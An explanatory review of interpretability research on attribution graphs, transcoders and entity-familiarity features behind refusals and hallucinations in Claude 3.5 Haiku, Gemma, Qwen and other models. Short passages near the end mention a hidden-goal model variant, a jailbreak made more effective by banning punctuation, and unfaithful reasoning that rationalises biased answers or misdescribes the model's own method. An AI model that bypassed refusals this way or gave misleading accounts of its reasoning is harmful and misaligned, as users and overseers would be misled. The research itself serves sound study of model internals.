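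The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity feature is active on "Michael Joordan", on the film "20 Angry Men" and on the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". The words in the film title are common, so the feature isn't just responding to rare words.

To test whether these features affect refusals, the researchers steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown items. Raising the unknown-entity feature made the model decline nearly every time. When they altered its weights so that no component could write in that feature's direction, it declined much less often than usual. Raising the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly. The larger Gemma model and Llama showed similar but weaker effects.

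Haiku shows almost the reverse pattern. Known-answer features easily made it guess about Batkin, but unknown-name features couldn't make it decline to answer about Jordan. In Gemma, the unknown-entity feature could make the model decline even a question about a famous basketball player. Both models use familiarity to decide whether to answer, but they don't appear to share a circuit. Gemma's unknown-entity feature also responds specifically to unfamiliar names, while Haiku's unknown-name features respond to last names in general.

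Ferrando and colleagues found their features with autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma, before its chat training. So the model already distinguished known names from unknown ones, and chat training seems to have connected this distinction to refusals. The same could be true of Haiku. When it completes the sentence about Batkin with "Pickleball", it may represent the name as unfamiliar and guess anyway, because nothing in plain text links an unfamiliar name to an apology. This is a conjecture, since Lindsey and colleagues don't describe a graph for that completion.

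In Gemma, recognizing a name also affects whether the model can recall facts about it. Certain attention heads retrieve facts from the name's position, and they attend more to known names. Increasing the unknown-entity feature's activation reduced this attention, even for known names. Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they would miss an effect like this in Haiku.

### Do other models decline by default?

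*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) reports the opposite default in Qwen3-1.7B. The model answered 30 per cent of 784 factual questions correctly and 51 per cent wrongly, and declined the other 19 per cent. All 147 questions it declined were about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of them mention a year. It got two-thirds of the questions about obscure older facts wrong but never declined one. Qwen therefore seems to attempt an answer unless the question contains a late date or a similar cue.

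Kazei also searched 32,768 autoencoder features for one that marks invented answers. The strongest candidates reflected only the topic or wording of the question. Several features did mark refusals, including one for the "As" that begins the model's usual phrase "As of my knowledge cutoff". This is consistent with the model answering by default and declining as the exception. However, the autoencoder failed to capture about half of the variation in the model's activity, so it may have missed a feature for invention too.

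When Kazei steered Qwen away from refusing, 77 per cent of the refusals in a sample of 30 became wrong answers. Steering in the same direction left 93 per cent of correct answers correct. As with Batkin and chess, removing the refusal led the model to guess rather than reveal knowledge it had withheld. Strong steering towards refusal made all 30 wrong answers start with refusal wording, but only 30 per cent ended as refusals. In the rest, Qwen went on to answer.

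Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, declined 97.5 per cent of the questions about recent events that it didn't get right. Kazei groups it with Haiku and Gemma 2 as a model that declines by default and suggests that post-training sets the default. Llama 3's training included a stage that taught it to decline questions it had been answering confidently but wrongly. This explanation is reasonable, but frequent refusals don't show that a model declines by default. A model that answers by default could decline just as often if it were good at detecting unfamiliar things. Gemma 2's default is also uncertain, because Ferrando and colleagues show that an unknown-entity feature causes refusals but not that the model would decline without it.

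Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models with between 3 and 14 billion weights. They used questions with no definite answer and questions whose accompanying text lacked the necessary information. Just before each model began its reply, they measured

$$\Delta(x) = z_{c^*}(x) - z_{a^*}(x)$$

where $z_{a^*}$ is the highest score of any token that could start an admission of ignorance, and $z_{c^*}$ is the highest score of any other token. If $\Delta$ is positive or zero, the model leans towards answering. The sign agreed with what the models went on to do in 97.6 per cent of cases.

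$\Delta$ was generally lower for unanswerable questions, so the models did detect that something was missing, but it was still zero or higher for 27 per cent of these questions. The researchers traced the decision whether to answer to a small set of attention heads and MLPs, typically about 5 per cent of the total. The components that push towards answering tend to act earlier in the network than those that push towards declining, which are often too weak to reverse the result.

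That looks more like Qwen than Haiku, since declining is a late correction to an attempt already under way. But Haiku also has a path towards naming a sport that competes with the apology, and the two studies use different kinds of question. A question about a very familiar person can be unanswerable, and recognising the name wouldn't help in that case. The results show that Haiku's default isn't universal, but they don't test how Haiku would handle such questions.

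### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

The Karpathy example suggests that a model can recognize a name without being able to answer questions about the person. The clearest evidence for this gap comes from Bielik, a family of Polish models. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four sizes of Bielik on famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Probes applied to a model's activity before it began to answer could separate famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, even in the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion weights.

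The ability to answer correctly came much later. Brzezinka sampled five one-sentence answers about each of 42 famous athletes and counted an athlete as correct only if a strict judge passed all five. From smallest to largest, the models got 0, 2, 10 and 19 athletes correct. A more lenient standard gave 6, 16, 24 and 33. The smaller models often identified the athlete correctly and then added achievements that never happened, an error that a signal of name familiarity does little to catch.

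The Bielik models also barely used the signal to decline. They declined only twice in 2,520 answers about athletes, some of whom were obscure or invented. A model can therefore represent the difference between a real champion and an invented one and still write a confident biography of the invented one.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), a follow-up with more model families, found the same gap between recognising names and declining to answer. The largest Bielik and PLLuM models (both adapted to Polish) and Qwen3-14B never declined in 1,600 answers each, although probes could distinguish real names from invented ones in all of them. Only Google's Gemma-4-12B declined, and it did so 52 to 64 per cent of the time for real people, depending on their profession, but only 3 per cent of the time for cities. Its decision seems to depend on caution about biographies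 as well as on familiarity.

Brzezinka then steered Gemma-4-12B along the difference between its average activity on famous names and on unfamiliar ones. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals for famous athletes from 24 to 100 per cent. When the model was steered towards "familiar", refusals for obscure and invented athletes fell from 73 per cent to zero, and it wrote fluent biographies of people it didn't know or who didn't exist. Steering in random directions at the same strength never produced a refusal and often turned the output into nonsense.

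Brzezinka's steering experiment is the closest parallel to the experiments on Batkin and Jordan, and its effects are cleaner. Pushing Gemma towards "unfamiliar" made it decline questions about famous people, which the unknown-name features did not do in Haiku. But the steering acted on every token as the model wrote, not only at the end of the question, and Brzezinka tested it on the same 42 names per group that had defined the direction. The experiment shows that familiarity can control refusals in Gemma, but not that the model normally decides this way.

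False recognition also occurs in newer commercial models. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person for 14 to 20 per cent of made-up names. The test examines only the models' answers, so it can't show whether the cause resembles Haiku's misfire.

### Catching invented answers

If a model's internal activity differs when it invents something, software could flag the invention as the model writes it. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to do this for names, dates, citations and similar details. They had models write long, detailed answers, used Claude with web search to label each detail as supported or not, and trained the probes to predict those labels from the models' internal activity.

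On Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe scored 0.87 for separating invented details from real ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training small additions to the model along with the probe raised the score to 0.90. Semantic entropy, an established method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, scored 0.71 and takes much more computation. But the labels contain errors. In a check on text with deliberate mistakes, the labelling system caught 81 per cent of the mistakes and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the unchanged details.

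The probes also detected wrong answers to mathematical problems, although the researchers had trained them only on invented details. They must therefore pick up something broader than whether a name is familiar. Ferrando and colleagues had seen a hint of this in a small Gemma chat model, where one feature was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. In ordinary text, that feature responds to phrases about things that are unknown or undisclosed. It separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of only 0.73, but unlike the recognition features, it concerns the answer and not just the name.

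Nguyen and colleagues used their circuit to improve models' decisions about when to answer. They trained a small network on the contributions of the heads and MLPs they had identified, and used it to decide whether a model should answer or decline. It was right 81 per cent of the time, 12 percentage points more often than the models' own decisions. It also cut unnecessary refusals from 32 per cent of answerable questions to 13 per cent. The models' activity evidently contained information about whether to answer that wasn't fully reflected in their own decisions.

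## How far can the graphs be trusted as accounts of the model?

An attribution graph is good evidence that a mechanism exists in Haiku when an intervention on the original model changes its answer in the specific way the graph predicts. It is much weaker evidence that a mechanism is absent, or that the mechanism it shows is the main cause of the answer. Later research has filled some gaps in the method, but has also found ways a transcoder can reproduce a model's activity accurately and still misrepresent how the model computes it.

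### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues got "satisfying insight" from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a rough estimate of how often the researchers felt they had learned something, not how often the graphs were correct, since a satisfying graph could still be wrong. A graph could also be unreadable even if Haiku handles the prompt quite simply.

Attribution graphs work poorly on prompts longer than about a hundred tokens, on answers that take many internal steps, and on reasoning spread over several sentences, since each graph explains only one token. They also work poorly on obscure names and garbled text, for which the transcoder has few features, and on answers that repeat a word from the prompt. The published cases are therefore mostly short prompts with familiar content and answers determined by a single token. Lindsey and colleagues call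 them a biased sample and make claims only about the particular examples. If Haiku uses messier mechanisms elsewhere, these cases make the model look tidier than it is.

The researchers tried to choose each case study before running interventions on it, which should have kept them from picking cases because the interventions worked. But they say that even in these cases, their findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

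### What the graphs leave out

Freezing the attention patterns can leave the most important step out of an attribution graph. Haiku answers B when asked which year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traces this answer to features on the "B" in the prompt, but doesn't show why Haiku attended to that option instead of the other two. A reader who didn't know the attention patterns were frozen could mistake this graph for a complete explanation.

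Kamath and colleagues, who studied the French antonym prompt, also returned to this question. They again broke attention down into pairs of features and found heads that attend to options carrying "correct answer" features. They confirmed the mechanism by suppressing those features on the right option and adding them to a wrong one. How Haiku recognises 1945 as correct is still unclear, because error nodes hide the inputs that come from the question.

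Using the same method, the researchers found two sets of attention heads involved when Haiku has to say whether a banana is yellow. One set responds when a property fits the thing it describes, and the other responds when the two clash. Suppressing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one at the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected Haiku to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear sign of this. A graph with frozen attention would show information moving from "banana" whether the colour fits or clashes, but it would not show that different heads had moved it.

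This improvement has drawbacks. To keep track of which head carries which information, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream. This makes effects that pass through MLPs nonlinear, so an edge may hold only for the exact prompt. The method also doesn't automatically identify why a head ignores a token, even though a head's attention to one token depends on its attention scores for the others.

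Error nodes hide a different part of the computation. In one test, a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. A graph with one readable path and large contributions from error nodes is more likely to mislead than one this obviously incomplete, because the readable path may not be the main one. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that error nodes contribute significantly even to the graphs they chose to publish.

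Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure the problem. The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features and prompt tokens instead of error nodes. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence that runs all the way from the prompt to the output through features. In one graph, of how the 18-layer model continues "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", the scores were 0.80 and 0.61. So about four-fifths of the input to important nodes was explained, but almost two-fifths of the total influence came from error nodes.

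Pruning makes the graphs even less complete. For a prompt asking for an acronym, the default setting kept 55 nodes and scored 0.70 for completeness, while a gentler setting kept 236 nodes and scored 0.87. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score the final diagrams, which have only a few labelled boxes, because they leave out dull but necessary parts, such as features that indicate a prompt is about mathematics. So there is no figure for how much of Haiku's answer a published diagram explains.

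A third gap is that the graphs leave out inactive features by default, but Haiku's answer about Michael Jordan depends on the can't-answer features being off. The researchers found this by comparing the Jordan question with the Batkin question, where the same features are on. Without a suitable second prompt, they would have had to search tens of millions of inactive features for the few that mattered.

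All three gaps make it risky to conclude that a model isn't doing something just because the graph doesn't show it. Lindsey and colleagues think that using graphs for safety checks might expose hidden reasoning if the researchers are lucky, but would very likely miss something important. Finding no problem would therefore be only slight evidence that a model is safe.

### Are the boxes in the diagrams real?

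Transcoder features are often narrower than the concepts researchers want to study. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no "say during" feature active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and the features were more specialised in larger transcoders. A smaller transcoder would have broader features but capture less of the computation.

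A narrow feature can also replace a broader one on some inputs. If a transcoder has separate features for New York and Los Angeles, its feature for American cities may be active on every American city except those two. Someone who labelled it "American cities" would then see it inactive on a prompt about New York and wrongly conclude that Haiku hadn't represented the city as American.

Merging narrow features into a supernode can restore the broader concept, but it can also hide differences between the features. If two prompts activate different sets of "during" features, it is hard to tell whether they use the same mechanism, so graphs can make Haiku's mechanisms look less general than they are.

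In the addition study, the researchers could check their labels by recording a feature's activity on all 10,000 sums. They had made numerous mistakes when working from text samples alone. For example, they had mistaken a lookup feature for 6 and 9 for a feature for sums ending in 5, because a 5 tended to follow where it was active. Ameisen and colleagues expect labels to be less reliable in areas such as refusals, where nobody can list all the possible inputs. A label like "unknown name" may cover features that do several jobs.

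*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) replaces some of the researchers' judgement with a procedure that groups features by their activity across prompts. It also compares each intervention on a labelled group with one on a random set of features, matched for size and distribution across layers. Changing any large set of features may alter the output, so a label is informative only if its group has a different effect from a random one.

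### How well do graphs predict interventions?

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs more systematically than the case studies did. On 20 prompts, they set each feature to zero in turn and measured how much the output changed. A feature's total influence in the graph predicted the size of the change better than its direct edge to the output or its activity did. The indirect paths in the graphs therefore contain information about the model.

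They also compared the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another with the effect of removing the first. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph puts the effects in exactly the right order. This is a good result, but the comparison ignores whether an effect is positive or negative. Some of the agreement is probably built into the test, because each intervention covered the feature's own layer and the next two, where direct effects follow from the same arithmetic as the graph.

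The local replacement model did less well in a broader test. The researchers disturbed both it and the original 18-layer model in the same way at one token, then compared the resulting changes in later layers. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The normalised squared error was about 0.4, and the two models differed considerably more in later layers. Errors in the size of the changes were worse than errors in direction, and larger transcoders did not help.

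These figures come from the smaller model, whose best transcoder had a reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent, compared with 21.7 per cent for Haiku's. The two errors aren't strictly comparable, but they give no reason to expect the graphs to match Haiku more closely. Graphs seem fairly reliable over a few layers and much less so over many, and most of the interesting claims about Haiku concern effects that reach the output, which can span many layers.

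The case studies may succeed despite this because their tests are less demanding. The researchers usually change a whole group of features strongly and check only whether the effects go in the expected direction. In principle, the graph predicts the effect of changing any single feature at any layer, but the published interventions don't test most of those predictions.

### What an intervention can confirm

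The researchers intervene on the model using constrained patching, which fixes the MLP outputs up to a chosen intervention layer. Up to that layer, the direct effects on other features match the graph by construction, and the procedure blocks any further effects those features would have had on the fixed layers.

Beyond the intervention layer, the MLPs respond freely and the graph's prediction can fail. Other mechanisms may outweigh the direct effect, or a chain of features in the graph may not exist in Haiku. When researchers suppress one supernode, a diagram may show another falling to a tenth of its normal activity. If both are below the intervention layer, that drop may be weak evidence about Haiku, so changes in Haiku's answer are stronger evidence.

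An intervention that changes the model's answer doesn't confirm every arrow in the graph. If suppressing a feature removes a word, the feature matters for that word at that suppression strength, but it could affect the output by a route the graph doesn't contain. Replacing one concept with another, such as swapping Texas for California, is more convincing evidence.

The methods paper's experiments also kept attention patterns fixed during interventions, so they could not detect effects that work by redirecting attention. When Kamath and colleagues intervened on attention heads, they found that other heads compensated. To stop Haiku from repeating the name "Sally" after "Aunt", they had to change 3 to 10 per cent of all heads. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, changing less than half as many was enough. A weak effect can therefore mean either that a component is unimportant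 or that other components compensated for the change.

Lindsey and colleagues report few failed interventions. In the clearest failure, intervening on the unknown-name features didn't make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. They say this may mean that the transcoder had learned a different mechanism from Haiku's.

Other researchers have called for stricter statistical controls. Jacopin based the random controls in his rhyme experiments on work by Méloux and colleagues (2025), which draws a comparison with a brain scan that seemed to detect activity in a dead salmon. He also repeated his procedure on a copy of Gemma 2 2B with random weights, which could not contain any learned mechanism. The procedure made the target word at most 3.5 times as likely in that copy, compared with almost ten million times in the trained model, so the procedure alone does not explain the effect in the trained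 model.

### Right output, different route

A transcoder may compute the outputs it learns to match in a different way from the model. Researchers call a transcoder mechanistically faithful if it computes them the same way. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how a transcoder can fail to do this even on a trivial task.

His model takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. It handles every number separately, with two units:

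$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the number in position $i$ of the list, $y_i$ is the output for it, and ReLU is a function that turns negative values into zero. Trained on random lists, a transcoder learns the same units. Olah then made 5 per cent of the training examples identical, using a list $\mathbf{p}$ with 1 in the first three positions and 0 in the rest. The transcoder learned an extra feature that contributes

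$$\mathbf{p}\,\text{ReLU}(\lambda\,\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{x} - b)$$

where $\lambda$ is a scaling factor and $b$ sets a threshold. This feature recognises the repeated list and outputs it whole. It gives the right answer with one active feature instead of three, which lowers the sparsity penalty, but the original model has no unit for this list.

The difference appears when one of the numbers changes slightly. If the second number rises from 1 to 1.1, only the second output of the original model changes. In the transcoder, the new feature becomes more active and raises the first and third outputs too. Olah therefore suggests training transcoders to match the model's response to small changes as well as its output, by adding the penalty

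$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{v}}\left\|J_{\text{MLP}}\mathbf{v} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\mathbf{v}\right\|^2$$

where each $J$ is the Jacobian that describes those responses and $\mathbf{v}$ is a random direction. In the toy model, this removed the false feature but slightly distorted some others. Olah presents the work as preliminary. He also doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in a real model, because superposition adds responses that have no useful interpretation.

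A language model's training text contains many repeated passages, so a transcoder for that model could memorise phrases that the model itself produces by more general means. Nobody has shown that this happened with Haiku.

The cross-layer design also risks hiding intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, an ICML 2026 paper, tests this on a hand-built network with four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. The network's first layer determines whether $a$ differs from $b$ and whether $c$ differs from $d$, and its second layer checks whether both are true. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without any second-layer features. Its first-layer features recognised whole combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. A graph based on this transcoder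 would therefore show the network's two-step computation as a single step.

The training penalty explains why. It depends on the length of the single vector formed by joining all of a feature's decoder vectors. If a feature has one decoder vector of length 1 and gains another of length 1 for a later layer, the joint length rises only to $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41). Using a second feature for the later layer would bring the total to 2. The tanh in the penalty can make the increase smaller still. So if an early feature can write the result of a later step, training favours that over using a separate feature to represent the step.

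The paper finds signs of this in real models too. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, the cross-layer transcoder had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had a similar number in each layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the first two layers made nearly all the contributions to the output in cross-layer graphs, but in per-layer graphs the contributions were spread over the whole model. This evidence is indirect because nobody knows the true circuits, and because cross-layer transcoders are meant to move some activity to earlier layers by merging chains like the one for Copenhagen.

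That merging can also hide interactions between layers. In the per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt, features for Copenhagen activate a feature for Denmark, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the cross-layer graph can't show this. If the original model works this way, the cross-layer graph misrepresents it.

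This bias affects some conclusions about Haiku more than others. It would tend to hide intermediate steps, so it can't easily explain why the graphs contain a Texas step between Dallas and Austin. The direct edge from Dallas to "say Austin" is more doubtful, because an unfaithful transcoder could produce such a shortcut. The bias is another reason not to conclude that Haiku never represents a carry just because its addition graph has no carrying step.

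### One prompt at a time

In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a joint review of this research. It describes attribution graphs as "execution traces", because a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds any two numbers. The review also warns that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures, because they are trained to preserve information but not the shape in which the model stores it. A transcoder can therefore split a helix of numbers into many lookup features that are each correct for their own inputs but don't show the pattern that connects them.

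Transcoders let researchers look beyond single prompts, because part of the connection between two features is the same for every input. Ameisen and colleagues used these fixed connections to map addition. Elsewhere they found many strong connections between features that seem unrelated. Even among the strongest, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together in their sample. Such connections probably never affect the model's output. Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together removes many of them, but it can also discard real inhibition, where one feature matters because it keeps another switched off.

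### Replications and replacements

Several groups have rebuilt the method for open models. The library Anthropic released in 2025 has since added support for Qwen3-4B and cross-layer transcoders, and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, wrote a separate one. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, the AI company Goodfire trained cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small and studied a task that requires choosing a larger number. Goodfire picked this task because researchers had already worked out its circuit by other means. According to the joint review, these efforts reproduced many of the original findings and gave generally sensible graphs, with some missing or uninterpretable parts. The mechanisms in small models were often less interesting than Haiku's, and in many cases the graphs had too many error nodes to trace the important circuit.

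The review also compares transcoder designs on GPT-2. Cross-layer transcoders generally had better replacement scores than per-layer ones, even with the same number of parameters. But shorter paths raise this score. If a fifth of the input at every step comes from error nodes, a path of 2.3 steps retains about 60 per cent of its influence and one of 3.7 steps about 44 per cent. A transcoder could therefore score higher by wrongly skipping a step.

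In another experiment, they trained a set of transcoders further so that the whole replacement model would match GPT-2's predictions more closely. The mismatch in predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score got slightly worse, dropping from 0.723 to 0.705, so a replacement model that predicts better doesn't necessarily give more complete graphs.

Arora and colleagues trace circuits through a model's own neurons instead of transcoder features. They find that MLP neurons can describe a computation as sparsely as autoencoder features can. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, they could control a model's behaviour with about 100 neurons. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly worse than transcoder features, but they selected neurons by how active they were, whereas Arora and colleagues used gradients to estimate each neuron's effect on the output. Every unit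 in a graph of neurons exists in the model, though the graph can still be hard to read.

Other researchers are trying to include attention in the graphs. The Transformer Circuits Thread describes multitoken transcoders, which replace an attention layer with features that carry information between tokens. Kamath and colleagues decided against them for their graphs because errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated. The research group OpenMOSS has developed "complete replacement models", which have interpretable units for both attention and MLPs. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals, can now draw graphs that include attention for Qwen3-1.7B, including one for the Dallas prompt.

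### Newer Claude models

Each new model needs its own transcoder, and training one takes more computation as models grow. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor, and that one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,844 hours. Both transcoders are far smaller than the one used for Haiku.

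Anthropic has continued to use 3.5 Haiku for much of its published work on circuits. Kamath and colleagues took their examples from it, and the case studies for HeadVis, a tool for examining attention heads introduced in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2026, also use it. The study that revisited the carrot couplet in Claude Opus 4.6 used natural language autoencoders instead of attribution graphs and didn't trace the features that connect the plan to the words before the rhyme.

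## Which findings surprised the authors, and which did they expect?

Lindsey and colleagues argue that attribution graphs led them to mechanisms they wouldn't have guessed. They were surprised by Haiku's rhyme planning and by several features of how it adds numbers. They were also surprised that a variant of Haiku trained to pursue a hidden goal represented that goal all the time, even when it wasn't relevant.

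Most of the other findings matched the team's expectations or earlier research. Some of the surprises also had precedents. Other researchers had already found signs of planning in neural networks, and had seen a language model compute the last digit of a sum separately from its rough size.

### How surprising was the planning?

Lindsey and colleagues first looked for improvisation in the model's poems, and did not suspect planning until they saw features for it. Anthropic's summary goes further, saying the team had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead. Perrigo, in *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, also reported that the researchers had expected Claude to look for a rhyming word only at the end of the line.

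However, Joshua Batson, one of the paper's 27 authors, told VentureBeat on the day the papers came out that he would have guessed beforehand that the model thinks ahead in various contexts. He considered the couplet the most compelling evidence of this yet.

These statements can all be true. A researcher can believe that language models sometimes think ahead and still expect one to improvise a simple couplet. The team may also have been divided, or Batson may have found the result easier to predict once he had seen it. The accounts suggest that the team was not looking for planning in this circuit, but they don't show that everyone on the team had thought language models incapable of it.

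### Research on planning before 2025

Lindsey and colleagues describe the earlier evidence of planning in language models as relatively limited, and present the couplet as adding to it. That earlier evidence includes a 2023 finding by Pal and colleagues that a simple linear readout of a model's activity at one token can sometimes predict later tokens, and that changing the activity can change those tokens. In 2024, Pochinkov and colleagues found that the line breaks between paragraphs carry information about the topics of later paragraphs. Similarly, in Haiku, the line break holds candidate endings for the next line.

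Networks that play games also show evidence of planning. Jenner and colleagues showed in 2024 that a chess-playing network represents good future moves and uses them to choose its current one. Several studies have examined how networks learn to plan in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. These results show that a network can learn to look ahead without anyone programming it to. But looking ahead is an obvious advantage in chess, and it is less clear that a model trained to predict the next word would need to do it.

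Training can encourage a language model to prepare for later words. Later positions can draw on what the model computed at earlier ones, so an error in predicting a later word can lead training to adjust the earlier computation too. In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024), Wu and colleagues distinguished two ways a model's activity could come to contain information about later words. In pre-caching, the model prepares for later words by computing something it doesn't need for the next one. In breadcrumbs, whatever the model computes for the next word also happens to help with later ones, without any preparation.

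To tell the two apart, Wu and colleagues used "myopic training", which trains the computation at each position only to predict the next token. A model that relies on pre-caching should do worse when trained this way. They found evidence that small models such as GPT-2 do little pre-caching but that it becomes more important in larger models, and concluded that larger models plan for the future in a way that small ones cannot.

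A reader of this work in 2024 could reasonably have predicted that a model as capable as Haiku would prepare for some later words. At least one person had already raised the idea for rhyme without seeing an attribution graph. A forum post called *anticipation in llms*, online by April 2024, discusses a GPT-3 poem in which "shell" at the end of one line rhymes with "tell" at the end of the next. The post suggests that the possible later use of "tell" might influence the model's choice of "shell". This kind of planning differs slightly from Haiku's because it involves choosing a word that will be easy to rhyme with, and the post presents the idea only as initially plausible.

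Before the Haiku study, researchers could sometimes read a future word from a model's activations, but this didn't establish planning, because the word might only be a by-product of predicting the next token. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) has since given reason to take that possibility seriously. The researchers scored features in Gemma 2 for how far they were pre-cached, meaning computed for use at later positions. They then trained linear readouts to predict tokens up to five places further ahead, and checked which features the readouts relied on. Pre-caching scores correlated negatively with this reliance at every distance, so the pre-cached features contributed less to these predictions than features the model needed for the next token. The paper concludes that this kind of look-ahead comes from overlap between the features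 useful at different positions, rather than from implicit planning.

This is compatible with the results on rhyme, because the readouts were trained on a broad range of text, where there is usually no reason to settle on a particular word several tokens ahead, and a model could plan its rhymes without planning much else. It also means the team had good reason not to assume the model would plan the couplet. The couplet analysis goes beyond the earlier work on language models by showing several candidate words at the line break, how the rhyme selects them, and how one of them affects the wording before it.

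### Surprises about addition

Lindsey and colleagues list three surprises about addition: the overall structure of the circuit, the range of texts in which lookup-table features are active, and the way Haiku stores intermediate sums. They don't say what structure they had expected. In its summary, Anthropic mentions two possibilities, a huge memorised table of sums and the method taught in schools, but doesn't say that anyone on the team had predicted either. This makes it harder to judge how surprising the structure was to them than in the case of rhyme, where they described the circuit they expected.

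The overall structure was also the least new of the three to the field. Zhou and colleagues had already separated the last digit from the rough size in GPT-2 XL in 2024, and other researchers had described addition in terms of simple rules or positions on dials. Lindsey and colleagues discuss all of this work, and mainly add a step-by-step account of how one model combines the parts, including the lookup features in the middle.

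The range of the lookup features is a better example of a result that was hard to guess. The researchers noticed it while reading passages that activate the feature for 6 and 9. To test for it in advance, someone would have had to suspect that Haiku uses the same feature to add 36+59 and to work out the year of a journal volume by addition. Lindsey and colleagues cite no earlier evidence of such reuse in language models. This is also one of the better supported surprises, because they tested it with an intervention on the journal citation.

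However, the first step in this discovery required only a dictionary of features and a collection of text to search, which researchers can also have with a sparse autoencoder. The attribution graph became useful afterwards, when it showed how the feature combined with information about the journal's founding year.

The evidence that Haiku stores intermediate sums is weaker, because it comes from a single graph that the researchers didn't test with interventions. This surprising result may reflect how Haiku works, but it could also be an artifact of the transcoder.

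### Smaller surprises

Lindsey and colleagues argue that the details of a mechanism can be hard to guess even when its outline is unsurprising. Someone who suspected that the planned word "rabbit" shapes the line might not have guessed that it does so through features for comparisons that end in a noun. In the Dallas example, it was obvious that the word "capital" would matter, but less obvious that Haiku would need separate features for saying the name of a capital.

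The Dallas graph contains both a two-step route through Texas and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. This combination agrees with earlier studies, which found evidence of two-step recall in language models but also found that it isn't always present and doesn't explain all of their behaviour. A researcher who tested only for the two-step route would have found it and might not have looked for anything else. In the couplet, Haiku has features at the end of the line that promote "rabbit", and a team that looked only there could likewise have taken them as confirmation that the model improvises.

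The researchers studied a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training, that tricked Haiku into starting a dangerous answer. They expected Haiku to keep going for a while once it had started, and it did. They had not expected features for the start of a new sentence to help it break off and refuse. This suggested that Haiku would take longer to refuse if it had fewer chances to end a sentence, which they could test without looking inside the model. When they asked it not to use punctuation, the jailbreak became somewhat more effective, as predicted, so the unexpected finding was probably more than a product of the transcoder. The graphs didn't capture the whole mechanism, though, because part of it works through attention.

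Part of the circuit for familiar names also surprised the researchers. They had expected features for a famous person such as Michael Jordan to suppress the unknown-name features, but they had not expected Haiku to have general known-answer features that are active for many different people and things. Ferrando and colleagues had already reported similar features in Gemma and Llama. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge the similarity, so their surprise reflects what they had in mind when they began more than what the field knew when the paper came out.

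### Findings that fitted expectations

The clearest case of an expected result is the study of unfaithful reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues write that they analysed these prompts with "a clear guess for what the result might be". Earlier work supported this guess. Turpin and colleagues had reported in 2023 that when researchers bias a model towards a wrong answer, it often writes an explanation that rationalises that answer. Earlier studies had shown this by changing the prompt or the written reasoning and observing the effect on the answer. The Haiku study adds evidence about the model's internal steps, such as dividing the user's answer by 5 to find a cosine that would produce it.

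It is harder to tell whether Lindsey and colleagues expected Haiku's incorrect account of its own addition. They give no prediction, saying only that they were curious whether Claude could describe its method, and they relate the result to the cases of unfaithful reasoning. Anthropic introduces it in the summary with the word "Strikingly", but the paper doesn't list it among its surprises. The earlier research made a mismatch plausible, but it mostly concerned reasoning written before an answer, not explanations given afterwards.

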